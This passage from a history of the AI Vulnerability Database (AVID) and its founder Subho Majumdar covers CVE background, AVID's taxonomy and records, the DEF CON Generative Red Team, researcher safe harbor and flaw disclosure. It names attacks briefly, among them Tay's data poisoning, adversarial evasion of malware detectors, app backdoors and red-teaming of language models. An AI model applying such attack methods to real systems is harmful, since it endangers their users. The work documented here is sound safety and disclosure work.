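# Subho Majumdar and the founding of the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID)

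## Why AVID was started, and by whom

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is a public collection of records on how artificial intelligence systems fail, with schemes for classifying the failures. Some records describe attacks, such as ways of getting past an AI malware detector. Others describe unintended failures, such as gender bias in a language model. Subho Majumdar, a statistician working in the US technology industry, started AVID around 2022, and the first version went online in January 2023. Volunteers run it, and anyone can propose an addition. AVID's parent organization is a US nonprofit, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA).

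Majumdar and his collaborators took the idea from computer security, which has kept a shared public list of software flaws since 1999. They argued that AI needed something similar, and that the existing list could not cover AI failures without changes.

### How software security keeps track of flaws

Someone who finds a security flaw in published software can request an identifier for it under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system. MITRE, a US nonprofit that does research for the government, maintains the system. According to *CVEs and the NVD Process*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, the finder contacts MITRE or one of the companies and research groups authorized to issue identifiers. That organization decides whether the flaw qualifies and whether it is one flaw or several. It then issues a number with a short description of the type of flaw, the vendor and the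 affected code.

A CVE number lets security staff be sure they are discussing the same issue and coordinate their work on it, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. A scanning tool detects that a company's web server runs version 2.2.31 of Apache, a common server program. A lookup links that version to CVE-2017-9788, and the company knows it should install a newer one. So much security work relies on these numbers that flaws without one tend to be overlooked. When US government rules require agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which accepts only flaws with CVE numbers.

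The NVD is the US government's database built on top of the CVE list. NIST staff add to CVE records a severity score from 0 to 10, a code for the type of weakness, and a machine-readable statement of which products and versions are affected. Until 2026 NIST aimed to do this for every record. Growing volume then forced it to limit the work to flaws that attackers are known to exploit and flaws in software that the federal government uses or in certain critical software. The CVE list had about 140,000 entries by August 2020, and for its 25th anniversary the CVE Program counted more than 400 organizations in 40 countries that could issue identifiers.

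### Why learned models fit the scheme badly

Spring and colleagues worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, home of the CERT Coordination Center, which issues CVE identifiers. Two years before AVID appeared, they conducted a thought experiment about what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. Ordinary programming mistakes in machine-learning software posed no difficulty, and a memory error in TensorFlow, a widely used library for building models, already had an identifier. The difficulties arose with flaws in the learning method and in the trained model.

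As their test case, Spring and colleagues used CERT's published warning that an attacker can craft an input to make a classifier trained by gradient descent give whatever wrong answer the attacker wants. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, adjusts the network's parameters in small steps that reduce its error. Spring and colleagues went through the CVE rules line by line and concluded that the classifier flaw deserved an identifier. The rules leave the meaning of "vulnerability" largely to the body that issues the identifier.

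The obstacles were mostly practical. Nobody owns gradient descent, so there was no vendor to notify. Researchers knew of no secure way to train a model with it, so there was no patch to install. The standard severity formula is based on a reasonable worst case, and since the same method might be used to steer a car, the flaw scored the maximum of 10. The authors suspected that the formula was at fault. Scanners would not find the flaw, because companies rarely reveal which algorithms their products use. Several of the authors and CERT's analysts thought such problems belonged in a list of general weakness types and should not have CVE numbers.

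Another problem is deciding what counts as a fault in a system that is expected to be wrong some of the time. A spam filter with a 1% error rate may be working as designed. Spring and colleagues suggested that an acceptable error rate could serve as the security policy, so that an attacker who drives errors above it has exploited a vulnerability. But they warned that analysts find statistical policies hard to reason about. Cattell, Carson and Chowdhury later made a similar point to hackers in *Growing the Community of AI Hackers with the Generative Red Team*, arguing that people have to hunt for, report and pay for bugs differently because an AI component may make a small number of mistakes.

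Spring and colleagues excluded fairness and stability from their study, reasoning that people do not usually treat them as security questions. AVID's founders wanted to cover them. The vulnerabilities listed in AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* include demographic bias in a dataset or model, incomplete or poor-quality data, and a model's oversensitivity to small changes in its input. Such a fault may lie entirely in the data, and it can do harm without an attacker.

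In 2022, NIST, a US government agency, asked for comments on a draft framework for managing AI risk. Majumdar, Butters and Cattell responded for the group with *Comments from AI Vulnerability Database on the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*. They quoted the CVE definition of a vulnerability as a weakness in the logic of software or hardware that damages confidentiality, integrity or availability when someone exploits it, and asked for a wider definition that would include unintentional design flaws. A model can work worse for one group of people than for another without anyone exploiting it and without damage to any of those three properties.

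The request was reasonable, but the CERT thought experiment suggests that the definition was the smaller obstacle. Issuing bodies could already interpret it broadly, and widening it would not have produced a vendor, a patch or a scanner. A separate database could at least record a failure without waiting for any of these. Well after AVID's launch, *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) analyzed AI-related entries from 2021 to 2025 on the premise that it was still unclear whether CVE could capture them adequately.

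### What other collections already covered

In 2022, two public collections dealt with AI failures. MITRE ATLAS organizes techniques for deliberately attacking AI systems, with supporting case studies. The AI Incident Database gathers reports of harms and near-harms from systems in use.

Unlike ATLAS, AVID included failures that no one intended. It was also meant to be more detailed than the AI Incident Database, whose reports describe deployed systems going wrong. AVID's founders wanted each record to identify the specific model or dataset and include enough information for someone else to reproduce the result. Their FAQ uses the example of bert-base-uncased, a language model that anyone can download. An engineer would benefit from seeing its bias scores before building on it. Majumdar and colleagues described the ideal record as one with the category of trust at issue (such as fairness),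 the metric, a way to obtain the model, and the code to repeat the test.

They did not intend to compete with the older collections. In AVID's *Introduction* to its database, the group described the project as "both an extension of, and a bridge between" the NVD, ATLAS and the AI Incident Database. This was AVID's own description of what it hoped to become. At the time of the NIST comments, the classification scheme meant to connect everything was still a plan.

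### Subho Majumdar

Majumdar, who publishes as Subhabrata Majumdar, studied at the Indian Statistical Institute in Kolkata and earned a doctorate in statistics from the University of Minnesota in 2017. Majumdar (2026), in *Curriculum Vitae*, lists that he worked at AT&T's research labs for three years from 2018, at the data and security company Splunk in 2021 and 2022, and at Amazon's video-streaming service Twitch in 2022 and 2023. He writes on his own site that he was on Splunk's security research team.

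His papers from just before AVID cover an unusually wide range of topics. One deals with detecting bias in geographic data, another with modeling network security. A third, which won a best-paper award at a 2022 workshop on machine-learning safety, proposes a way to measure whether language models answer consistently when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. Separate research communities usually studied fairness, security and reliability, and AVID would put all three in one database. Majumdar also co-wrote *Practicing Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a book for practitioners, with Pruksachatkun and McAteer.

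By AVID's first release, Majumdar was leading applied work on responsible AI at Twitch. The author's note to his *Introducing AVID v0.1* lists three nonprofit efforts that he founded: TrustML, Bias Buccaneers and AVID. Bias Buccaneers ran competitions with prizes for finding bias in AI, modeled on the "bug bounties" that software companies pay people for reporting security holes. In a case study for OECD OPSI (2022), which collects examples of public-sector innovation, the group says it launched its first competition on October 20, 2022, at a conference on AI security. That was within months of AVID's comments to NIST, and both projects applied a practice from computer security to AI ethics.

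Majumdar explained his motives most fully in an interview about Bias Buccaneers, rather than AVID, in Hello Future's *the bounty hunters gunning for algorithmic bias*. Companies have extensive guidelines on how AI should work, he said, "but no one knows how to apply them." He blamed engineers' lack of awareness of ethical issues and too little dialogue between them and management. He also wanted the wider public to confront bias in systems that people see as black boxes. Majumdar, Butters and Cattell made much the same complaint about applying guidelines in the NIST comments. They called putting risk principles into practice "a major roadblock" and asked how a small company like Stability AI, which had just released the image generator Stable Diffusion, was supposed to find the staff for NIST's framework.

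### The founding group and the question of credit

Those comments also contain the earliest firm list of people who spoke for AVID. Majumdar, Nathan Butters and Sven Cattell responded on the project's behalf to the draft NIST released on August 18, 2022.

Butters was a product manager at the data-visualization company Tableau. In the author's note to his *AVID Response to the NIST AI RMF*, he describes interests in both the humanities and computer science, and a wish to support the voices of people in the Global South. The response's request that NIST write guidance for affected communities and small businesses, as well as large companies, fits those concerns. Cattell came from security. He had built the training pipeline for malware-detection models at the software company Elastic, and in 2018 he founded the AI Village, a community of hackers and machine-learning specialists that meets at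 the DEF CON hacker convention.

Others' involvement in 2022 is less clear. AVID's *2023 in review* says that "a small group of us" wrote the first website, compiled the first records and assembled the classification scheme over the 2022 holiday season, drawing on discussions from the preceding months. Majumdar, Butters, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and Brian Pendleton wrote the review, but they do not say who was in the group. Blili-Hamelin is an ethicist with a doctorate in philosophy from Columbia University, and a contributor's note at Tech Policy Press names him as AVID's taxonomy lead. Pendleton is an AI security researcher who also helped lead the AI Village. Carol Anderson's documented work dates from 2023. The review lists her among AVID's "leads" for that year, when she also wrote the post *ARVA Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*, about the nonprofit's response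 to another federal agency.

The best outside evidence on who founded AVID is a passing remark in AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, where an organizer of a DEF CON event refers to "Subho Majumdar who founded AVID." The writer is almost certainly Cattell, who presented the event with Austin Carson and Rumman Chowdhury, the two people the writer names as fellow organizers. The remark carries some weight because Cattell had signed AVID's comments to NIST and could have claimed some of the credit.

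Majumdar's own use of "founded" is less conclusive. He also applies the word to Bias Buccaneers, where Hello Future calls him one of several co-founders and Cattell and colleagues list five people behind the project, so it does not rule out partners at AVID. Still, neither the first-release post nor the biographies in the 2023 review call anyone a co-founder of AVID. Butters and Pendleton are "founding directors" of ARVA, and Blili-Hamelin is an officer. ARVA became a recognized US nonprofit in April 2023, three months after the database went online. On this evidence, Majumdar is AVID's founder, and Butters and Cattell were with him by the time of the NIST comments. How the rest of the early work was divided is not clear.

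### The mission as first published

Kotti Sasikanth, not Majumdar, wrote AVID's first blog post, the undated *Hello World!*. Sasikanth was a master's student in artificial intelligence at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur who took part in several open research communities. The post introduced AVID as a place "by the community, for the community" that would help people who build AI deal with its likely faults. AVID would use a single classification covering security, ethics and performance for models, datasets and whole systems. The post's stated hope was that organizations would make AI products safer and more inclusive.

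AVID was meant mainly for builders. The group also expected it to give communities harmed by an AI system a way to contest that system, and to give regulators a clearer view of where the greatest harms came from.

Sasikanth also wrote that the AVID community evaluates models and datasets itself, "with responsible disclosure to interested parties." Under responsible disclosure, a custom in security, whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix before going public. Spring and colleagues observed that machine-learning researchers, by contrast, generally published attacks without warning anyone who developed or used the affected method. Makers could also be slow to respond. In the NIST comments, Majumdar and colleagues complained that the code-writing model Codex had been recommending insecure code to programmers and that Microsoft had taken months just to acknowledge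 the problem.

This promise went further than the CVE program, AVID's model, which catalogs vulnerabilities that other people find. AVID proposed to find some itself, with volunteers. The NIST comments are more cautious than Sasikanth's post. They list evaluation among AVID's "aspirational goals" and limit it to models and datasets that are open-source or accessible through an online interface, which outsiders can test without the maker's cooperation. The mission statement on AVID's website in 2026 still includes evaluating systems, models and datasets for specific harms, but it no longer mentions disclosure.

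## The first release: how AVID classified and recorded failures

AVID's first release, version 0.1, contained a classification scheme, 13 vulnerabilities and 5 reports. Majumdar announced it in a post that is undated on AVID's site. The first vulnerability, also labeled version 0.1, has a publication date of December 23, 2022 (AVID, 2022). The five reports date from November 9. The site went online in January 2023, so the volunteers seem to have finished their tests in early November, written at least some of the records before Christmas and opened the database to the public a few weeks later.

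AVID's *Database*, the public list of records, still has 13 vulnerabilities and 5 reports with "2022" in their identifiers, so readers can see what the first release contained. The year is part of AVID's numbering and does not date the failure. One of the 13 vulnerabilities, for example, concerns a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016. AVID regarded the release as preliminary. According to the OECD's *AI Vulnerability Database*, an entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, the group was working with companies and nonprofits to release version 1 by the end of summer 2023.

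### Two ways of sorting a failure

AVID designed its taxonomy for two kinds of user. Auditors, who assess systems for risks, use the "effect view", which sorts failures by what goes wrong. Developers use the "lifecycle view", which sorts them by stage of development.

The effect view has three domains: Security, Ethics and Performance (SEP). Each domain divides into categories and subcategories with their own codes. In E0101, the E stands for Ethics, the first 01 for a category within Ethics, and the second 01 for a subcategory, group fairness. S0403 is the Security code for an adversarial example, an input altered to make a model err. P0204 is the Performance code for accuracy.

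Choosing a code takes judgment. When ChatGPT attributed papers to the wrong authors, AVID (2023) filed the failure under Ethics, as "generative misinformation", but when it could not write a text without the letter "e", AVID filed that under Performance, as an accuracy problem. Both were wrong answers to simple requests, and another volunteer could reasonably have classified the first as an accuracy problem too.

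The lifecycle view has six stages, which AVID adapted from CRISP-DM, a widely used process for data-mining projects. A team works out what the business needs (L01), studies its data (L02), prepares the data (L03), develops a model (L04), evaluates it (L05) and deploys it (L06).

AVID's *Taxonomy Library* describes the two views as cross-sections of a single three-dimensional space. To locate a failure, a volunteer picks a domain, then a category or subcategory within it, then a stage. For example, researchers found a way to evade a Palo Alto Networks tool that detects web addresses generated by malware. AVID classified that failure under Security, adversarial example, and deployment. A failure can also occupy several points. The record on ChatGPT and the letter "e" lists four of the six stages.

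The third coordinate, which AVID defines as "the development lifecycle stage of a vuln", is the least clear because it could mean the stage where a fault arises or the stage where someone notices it. The record on gender bias in bert-base-uncased lists only the evaluation stage, although a language model picks up stereotypes earlier, from its training text. The stage listed there seems to be where a tester would find the problem. AVID made this view for developers, who would probably find it more useful to know where to prevent the problem.

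### Vulnerabilities and reports

The database has two kinds of entry, vulnerabilities and reports. A vulnerability describes a failure mode in general terms, as a CVE entry does, and may concern a dataset, a model or a whole system. A report documents one example of the failure, with an evaluation to support it. The first vulnerability, AVID-2022-V001, is gender bias in bert-base-uncased. It has two reports, based on different tests for the bias.

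AVID compared this structure to that of the AI Incident Database, which attaches reports to incidents. The resemblance is only partial, because the AI Incident Database's reports are mostly press accounts of the same event, whereas a second AVID report is supposed to supply new evidence, such as a test on another dataset. That evidence can strengthen the case for a vulnerability in a way that another press account usually cannot.

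AVID's *Base Classes*, part of the project's documentation, ranks reports by how much quantitative evidence they contain:

| Type | Evidence | Example from 2022 or 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | Qualitative evaluation of one sample or a handful | ChatGPT names the wrong authors for papers |
| Advisory | Qualitative evaluation of multiple incidents | ChatGPT fails to avoid a given letter |
| Measurement | Quantitative evaluation, with data and a metric | None |
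| Detection | A measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical | Gender bias in bert-base-uncased |

The ChatGPT records illustrate how these classes differ. Jaydeep Borkar, who submitted the report on wrong authors, asked ChatGPT to recommend papers on explainability and checked the answer. He found similar mistakes when he asked about privacy and two other subjects. His report counts as an issue because it rests on a handful of samples. Allen Roush of Oracle submitted the report on forbidden letters, in which ChatGPT "almost always fails". It counts as an advisory because it describes a pattern without giving a failure rate. It would have been a measurement if Roush had run a fixed set of prompts and reported the rate, and a detection if he had also set a threshold above which the rate was unacceptable.

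The ranking does not measure how serious a failure is. AVID (2023) has a record on software frameworks that let a language model execute queries directly. In one of them, boxcars.ai, a user could run code on someone else's machine just by asking for it. The report is an advisory, two steps below the bias reports, though a company running such an app would probably want to fix this flaw first. The record also shows how volunteers could misapply the scheme. Its only domain is Ethics, yet its subcategories include software vulnerability and model compromise, which both have Security codes.

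### Machine-readable tags and the Tay example

AVID adopted the taxonomy format of MISP, a platform that security teams use to share information about threats, so that software as well as people could read its classifications. According to AVID's *Schema*, a MISP tag has three parts: a namespace that identifies the taxonomy, a predicate that gives a broad category within it, and a value that gives a narrower subcategory. A single JSON file lists all the permitted combinations for a taxonomy.

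AVID's worked example is AVID-2022-V013, on Microsoft's chatbot Tay. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 6*, Microsoft released Tay on March 23, 2016 and removed it within 24 hours because it had posted racist, sexist and antisemitic tweets. Tay learned from the messages that Twitter users sent it, and some users deliberately sent it abuse. AVID gave the case four classifications, each of which becomes a tag:

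| Namespace | Predicate | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Effect view | Security | S0601: Ingest poisoning |
| Effect view | Ethics | E0101: Group fairness |
| Effect view | Ethics | E0301: Toxicity |
| Lifecycle view | Lifecycle | L06: Deployment |

The first tag covers the attack, in which users corrupted the data that Tay took in. The next two cover the harm, and the last records that the failure happened after release. A security analyst searching for poisoning attacks and an ethicist searching for toxic output would both find Tay, as AVID's founders hoped when they put the two fields in one database. But because the tags are only a list, they don't show that the poisoning caused the toxicity, or whether Tay would have been toxic without it.

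The format also allowed other taxonomies. Anyone could write their own as a JSON file and propose it to AVID, and a record could then have tags from several taxonomies. This later let AVID treat SEP as one taxonomy among several.

### Measuring gender bias in BERT

AVID-2022-R0001, the first report in the database, is closer to the kind of record the founders intended. It covers bert-base-uncased, a model that predicts missing words in a sentence, and uses the HONEST metric.

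Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy, in *HONEST*, proposed the metric as a way to count hurtful sentence completions. The tester starts with sentence templates that mention a man or a woman and have a blank to fill. A template might read "The woman works as a ...". The model supplies its likeliest words for the blank, and the tester looks each one up in a lexicon of hurtful words. If there are N templates, the model gives K words for each, and H of all those words are in the lexicon, then

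HONEST score = H / (N × K)

If a model completed 100 templates with five words each, and 20 of those 500 words were hurtful, the score would be 20/500, or 0.04. Nozza and colleagues found that the models they tested completed a sentence with a hurtful word 4.3% of the time, and that the hurtful words followed patterns specific to language and gender.

The score measures hurtfulness, so a model that insulted men and women equally could still score badly. To show gender bias, a tester has to compare the completions for women with those for men. AVID describes the bias in bert-base-uncased as "significant" and directed against women, but neither its vulnerability record nor the page for the companion report, AVID-2022-R0003, includes a score. That report used WinoBias, a dataset that tests whether a model links professions to gender by having it fill in pronouns. An engineer choosing between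 two models would want the scores, and AVID's FAQ had used bias scores for this same model to explain the database's purpose.

AVID classed R0001 as a detection, which means that a measured result counted as critical under some rule. AVID's *Auxiliary Classes* allows two kinds of rule, a fixed threshold and a statistical test. The rule here was more likely a statistical test, because an AVID app built by Majumdar runs HONEST on a model, calculates a p-value for each of ten categories of harm, and prepares a report for submission. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect.

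If R0001 came from the same procedure, "detection" means that a statistical test found the bias unlikely to be due to chance, not that the bias is large enough to matter. With enough test sentences, even a tiny difference will be statistically significant. A fixed threshold would address size, but someone would have to decide how much bias is too much. Spring and colleagues had faced the same question when they considered what error rate to accept from a classifier.

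The other three reports of the first release followed the same pattern. Two applied HONEST and WinoBias to a second language model, xlm-roberta-base. The third used BOLD, a collection of prompts about different social groups, on a small text generator, gpt-neo-125M. AVID (2022) recorded that the model's completions were more toxic for prompts about Islam than for those about other religions.

### Where the 40 vulnerabilities came from

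By the end of the 2023 list, AVID had recorded 40 vulnerabilities, the original 13 plus 27 more. Their titles and classes show that volunteers took most of them from the two older collections that AVID hoped to connect.

| Origin | 2022 records | 2023 records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 10 (V004–V013) | 8 (V017–V024) | 18 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 0 | 16 (V001–V016) | 16 |
| Evaluations of language models | 3 (V001–V003) | 3 (V025–V027) | 6 |
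| Total | 13 | 27 | 40 |

The ATLAS group is the easiest to confirm. At least five of the 16 records have the class "ATLAS Case Study", including the record of how researchers got past Cylance's malware detector by appending text to a malicious file. PromptRiskDB, an independent site that reproduces ATLAS entries, has counterparts for three more: the attack on machine-translation services, the replication of OpenAI's GPT-2, and the backdoor attack on mobile apps. The other eight have the same titles as ATLAS case studies. Volunteers seem to have added the group in one batch, since at least four of the records, including AVID-2023-V001 and AVID-2023-V014, have the same publication date, March 31, 2023.

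Titles are again the main evidence for matching AVID's records to the AI Incident Database. "TayBot" is the title of Incident 6. AVID-2023-V017 has the same title as Incident 1, on disturbing videos in the YouTube Kids app. AVID-2022-V004 shares its title with Incident 72, in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man because Facebook had translated his "good morning" as "attack them". AVID's early documentation supports the match for the rest of the first release. The database then had only two classes of record, evaluations of language models and incidents from the AI Incident Database, so the ten records from 2022 that are not evaluations must be incidents.

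The split between the two sources is slightly arbitrary because they have some overlap. ATLAS also has a case study of Tay, and AVID's documentation calls the case the "Microsoft Tay Poisoning incident". Tay appears once in the table, under the source whose title AVID used.

Of the 40 vulnerabilities, 34 (85%) were already in another public collection. Importing them was a sensible way to start, because it gave engineers one place to search and one set of codes for both attacks and accidents. But the imports gave engineers little help in reproducing the failures. AVID lists only eight reports from 2022 and 2023, and judging by their titles, all eight belong to the six language-model evaluations, which leaves none for the 34 imported vulnerabilities.

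Some of the imported records also fit AVID's own definitions poorly. AVID listed a security robot's fall into a fountain as a vulnerability, although its scheme would normally treat a single event as a report. Another record covers a faked video of Ukraine's president appearing to yield to Russia. The software that made the video presumably did what its user wanted, so it is hard to name the model that failed. Such cases belong in a collection of harms but are less useful in a database meant to warn engineers about particular models and datasets.

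Even in the original records, AVID made little use of the two layers. Only two vulnerabilities, the ones on bert-base-uncased and xlm-roberta-base, appear to have more than one report. Two of the three ChatGPT vulnerabilities have the same title as their only report. The project's software may have contributed to this, because according to AVID's *Datamodels*, it could turn a report into a new vulnerability but could not yet add a report to an existing one.

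At most three of the 40 vulnerabilities seem to have started with a submission from outside the project. At the launch, Majumdar had invited anyone to report a failure through an online form or by proposing a change to AVID's files on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The first three vulnerabilities look like the project's own work. Harry Saini of AVID and Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, the company that hosts the model, are credited for bert-base-uncased. That leaves the three ChatGPT records, and Roush and Borkar are the credited contributors for two of them. The last ChatGPT report dates from March 26, 2023.

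Part of the reason was the work of submitting a report. In a 2026 post, AVID acknowledged that almost all of its early submitters had struggled with the form's many fields. Those fields held the detail that was supposed to make AVID's records more useful than a news report, but volunteers had to find someone willing to fill them in.

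## The nonprofit, its volunteers and its partners, from 2023

AVID gained a legal home in April 2023, when the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA) became a recognized nonprofit. ARVA is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Its mission is to help people find and deal with faults in the AI systems that affect their lives, according to its Civic Tech Field Guide entry, *AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (AVAR)* (2025), which misprints the acronym.

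AVID's founders had built the database mainly for people who make AI, but ARVA's mission is to put the people affected by AI first. After April 2023, ARVA did much of its work at public testing events and in policy debates rather than on the database.

### Who decides what goes into the database

According to AVID's *Community*, six people lead the project: Majumdar, Butters, Blili-Hamelin, Pendleton, Anderson and Jekaterina Novikova. Other volunteers meet on the chat service Discord, where they follow the AI Village's code of conduct. The AVID team reviews reports sent through its online form, credits the senders, and adds each report to a new or existing vulnerability. People can suggest changes to the taxonomy by e-mail.

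Volunteers can propose records, but the team decides what happens to them. Outsiders sometimes describe contributors as having a larger role. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a survey of information sources for security analysts, describes AVID as a collection of vulnerabilities submitted by contributors, though contributors seem to have submitted few of the early ones.

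A 2023–2024 grant from the Brown Institute for Media Innovation at Columbia University was meant to give the community more control over AVID. *AVID*, the Brown Institute's summary of the project, names one team member, Blili-Hamelin. Communities would lead the editorial process and the taxonomy through a participatory governance structure. AVID would also hold workshops and study how people used its resources. People harmed by an AI system could then have influenced what counted as a failure, as well as reporting one.

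There is little public evidence that AVID carried out the main parts of this plan. The team still reviews submissions, and outsiders still comment on the taxonomy by e-mail. One known use of the grant was policy work. In Blili-Hamelin, Anderson and colleagues' *ARVA Announces Support for Open Letter on Voluntary Safe Harbor Protections*, ARVA's members thank the institute for helping pay for their time on a letter about legal protection for people who test AI.

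### The Generative Red Team

AVID's members had more visible success with a public contest, the Generative Red Team. Visitors to DEF CON in August 2023 could test language models from leading AI companies by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, a practice called red teaming.

Planning began a year earlier. Cattell had let visitors to the 2022 convention experiment with image generators and wanted to turn the idea into a proper event. He asked everyone he could think of for help, and Butters helped him write the first proposals, according to AI Village. They started with participants' safety, worrying that a model might produce something far worse than a player expected. One open-source model did so in a later trial, when it answered "My kids are 3, 5, and 6" with a detailed story about a kidnapping.

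The planners chose a "capture the flag" format, in which players pick challenges of varying difficulty from a board. Players would use secured laptops, which would make it harder to publish a discovery before the companies heard about it.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people posted its failures all over the internet, and AI companies lost interest in inviting more hackers to look for them. By the end of January 2023, Cattell and his colleagues had decided to cancel the contest. Austin Carson, founder of the nonprofit SeedAI, revived the plan with a trial at the South by Southwest festival in March, where 30 students from Houston Community College tested an open-source model. AVID members wrote most of the initial challenges. A software bug prevented grading, but the students enjoyed the trial, and the companies became much more interested.

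With White House support, eight developers of language models eventually joined, and about 2,200 people attended. By then Rumman Chowdhury was leading the design of the challenges. Blili-Hamelin coordinated AVID's work as a community partner, according to his profile at Data & Society, a research institute in New York. AVID's most important contribution was probably the proposals and challenges its members had supplied earlier, before any company had agreed to join the event.

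A second trial, at Howard University in July, showed how much work it takes to judge such findings. Participants produced about 10,000 model outputs in an hour and submitted a few hundred of them. The organizers needed roughly one grader for every five participants, and Cattell could not grade several submissions because he lacked the cultural background. AVID would face the same problem if it received that many reports, since it relies on a small team to review them.

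None of the eight reports that AVID lists for 2022 and 2023 came from the contest. The organizers had agreed to wait six months before disclosing what players found, so the results could not have entered the database that year.

ARVA's researchers also studied the event. According to Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023), people from ARVA and Data & Society attended to learn how red teaming fitted with other ways of assessing AI. They then did a longer study, interviewing 26 people and observing three public events. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) reported the results. Three of its seven authors were from ARVA.

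Singh and colleagues found that most red teaming of generative AI consists of giving people access to a finished model and asking them to provoke bad behavior with prompts. Military and security red teams have traditionally also examined the organization and routines around a system, because failures often start there. Singh and colleagues thought prompting was valuable but wanted AI testers to do the same. They also objected that public events let people evaluate systems only after companies have built them, with no say in the design. They thought these events also served to teach the public how models fail.

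This was a criticism of the kind of event AVID had helped create. It is based on interviews and observation, which are good evidence of how practitioners understand their work but cannot show whether public red teaming makes models safer.

### Protecting people who test AI

At DEF CON, visitors could attack the models without breaking any company's terms of service, but researchers working on their own had no such permission. In March 2024, Blili-Hamelin and 22 co-authors proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024), accompanied by an open letter that ARVA endorsed. They pointed out that leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Researchers who broke those terms risked a lawsuit or the loss of their accounts, and companies had already suspended some researchers without warning or a chance to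 appeal.

They asked companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would also protect their accounts from suspension. The legal promise alone would not be enough, because a suspended researcher also loses access to that model for all other work.

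Longpre and colleagues wrote that the risk of suspension led some researchers to delay studies or choose tamer subjects. Their evidence came from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, so it doesn't show how common the problem was.

Under the proposal, protection would depend on following set rules, to address the concern that people with bad intentions could pose as researchers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* lists protecting privacy and avoiding harm to users among researchers' obligations.

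That works well for the legal safe harbor, since a company can look at what someone did before deciding whether to sue. Account protection is harder, because someone has to decide in advance who counts as a researcher. The paper suggested letting trusted universities or nonprofits vouch for people, or giving suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Vouching could leave out unaffiliated volunteers, the kind of people AVID hoped to attract, and they could appeal only after losing access.

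Another reason for ARVA's support, according to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, was that even a voluntary policy would give a company practice in turning outsiders' reports into fixes, which might lead to deeper changes.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed the letter, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, but companies were slow to act. In July 2023, leading AI companies had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists found that few had kept the promise. Some paid for reports of security holes, but few offered concrete protection for safety research.

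### Whom to tell about a flaw

ARVA had already said what should happen after someone finds a flaw, in comments it sent to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) on June 12, 2023. The agency, which advises the US president on telecommunications, was gathering views on how to hold AI developers accountable. Anderson, Blili-Hamelin, Butters and Majumdar answered two of its 34 questions.

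In their first answer, they cited the CVE system and the NVD as models. According to Anderson's summary, ARVA wanted any open database of AI vulnerabilities to have a comprehensive taxonomy, severity scores and fixes where available, and a technical format that developers could build on. It also wanted a "robust adjudication process", with standards set by several groups and editors accountable to outsiders. By then AVID had a taxonomy and a format, but its own team still handled adjudication.

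In its second answer, on disclosure, ARVA argued that a finder should tell the company first if there is evidence that the company will take the report seriously and deal with the problem. Going public without warning the company should require approval from an adjudicating body, which would also explain the flaw to the people affected. Anderson does not say who would appoint or fund this body.

NTIA received roughly 1,447 comments, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023). NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (March 2024) took a similar view of security practice. The agency believed AI policy could "employ, adapt, and expand upon" existing cybersecurity and privacy arrangements, but warned in *Cybersecurity and Privacy Accountability Mechanisms*, a chapter of the report, that AI also required new approaches. According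 to *New Report from NTIA Calls for More AI Regulation*, NTIA recommended a national database of adverse AI incidents. With so many comments, it is impossible to tell whether ARVA's made a difference. The proposed database was also closer to the AI Incident Database, which records harms, than to AVID.

The main objection to ARVA's approach came from Cattell, a former ally who had signed AVID's comments to NIST in 2022, and two colleagues from Hugging Face, Ghosh and Kaffee. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, they accepted that security had a well-established disclosure process and that AI had only an ad hoc one. But they argued that machine learning needs its own process because models pose unique challenges.

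*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains some of the difficulties. A model lacks the clear line between exploited and not exploited that a conventional program has. Companies also run most consumer models on their own servers, so a user may not know which version produced a fault and may be unable to reproduce it after the company changes the model. AVID's reports on ChatGPT from early 2023 have this weakness, because OpenAI has since replaced the models behind it.

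ARVA and its critics held similar positions. ARVA had asked for mechanisms "analogous" to those in security and had always wanted them to cover unintentional failures. But its published summary included no solution for models whose changes outsiders can't see.

The second Generative Red Team, at DEF CON in 2024, tested a version of Cattell and colleagues' process. Participants received a document describing what the model was for, and had to support their reports with statistics. An independent panel settled disputes, much as ARVA had proposed for disclosure in general. None of ARVA's six leaders co-wrote the event's published case study, which has 13 authors, so AVID does not seem to have played a leading part in the event.

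ARVA's rule about telling the company first also depends on the company having a way to receive reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2026), in *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features*, examined how 264 AI vendors handled reports of flaws. Some vendors welcomed reports about AI, some had policies that did not mention AI, and others excluded AI flaws or had no channel for reporting them.

### A shared reporting form

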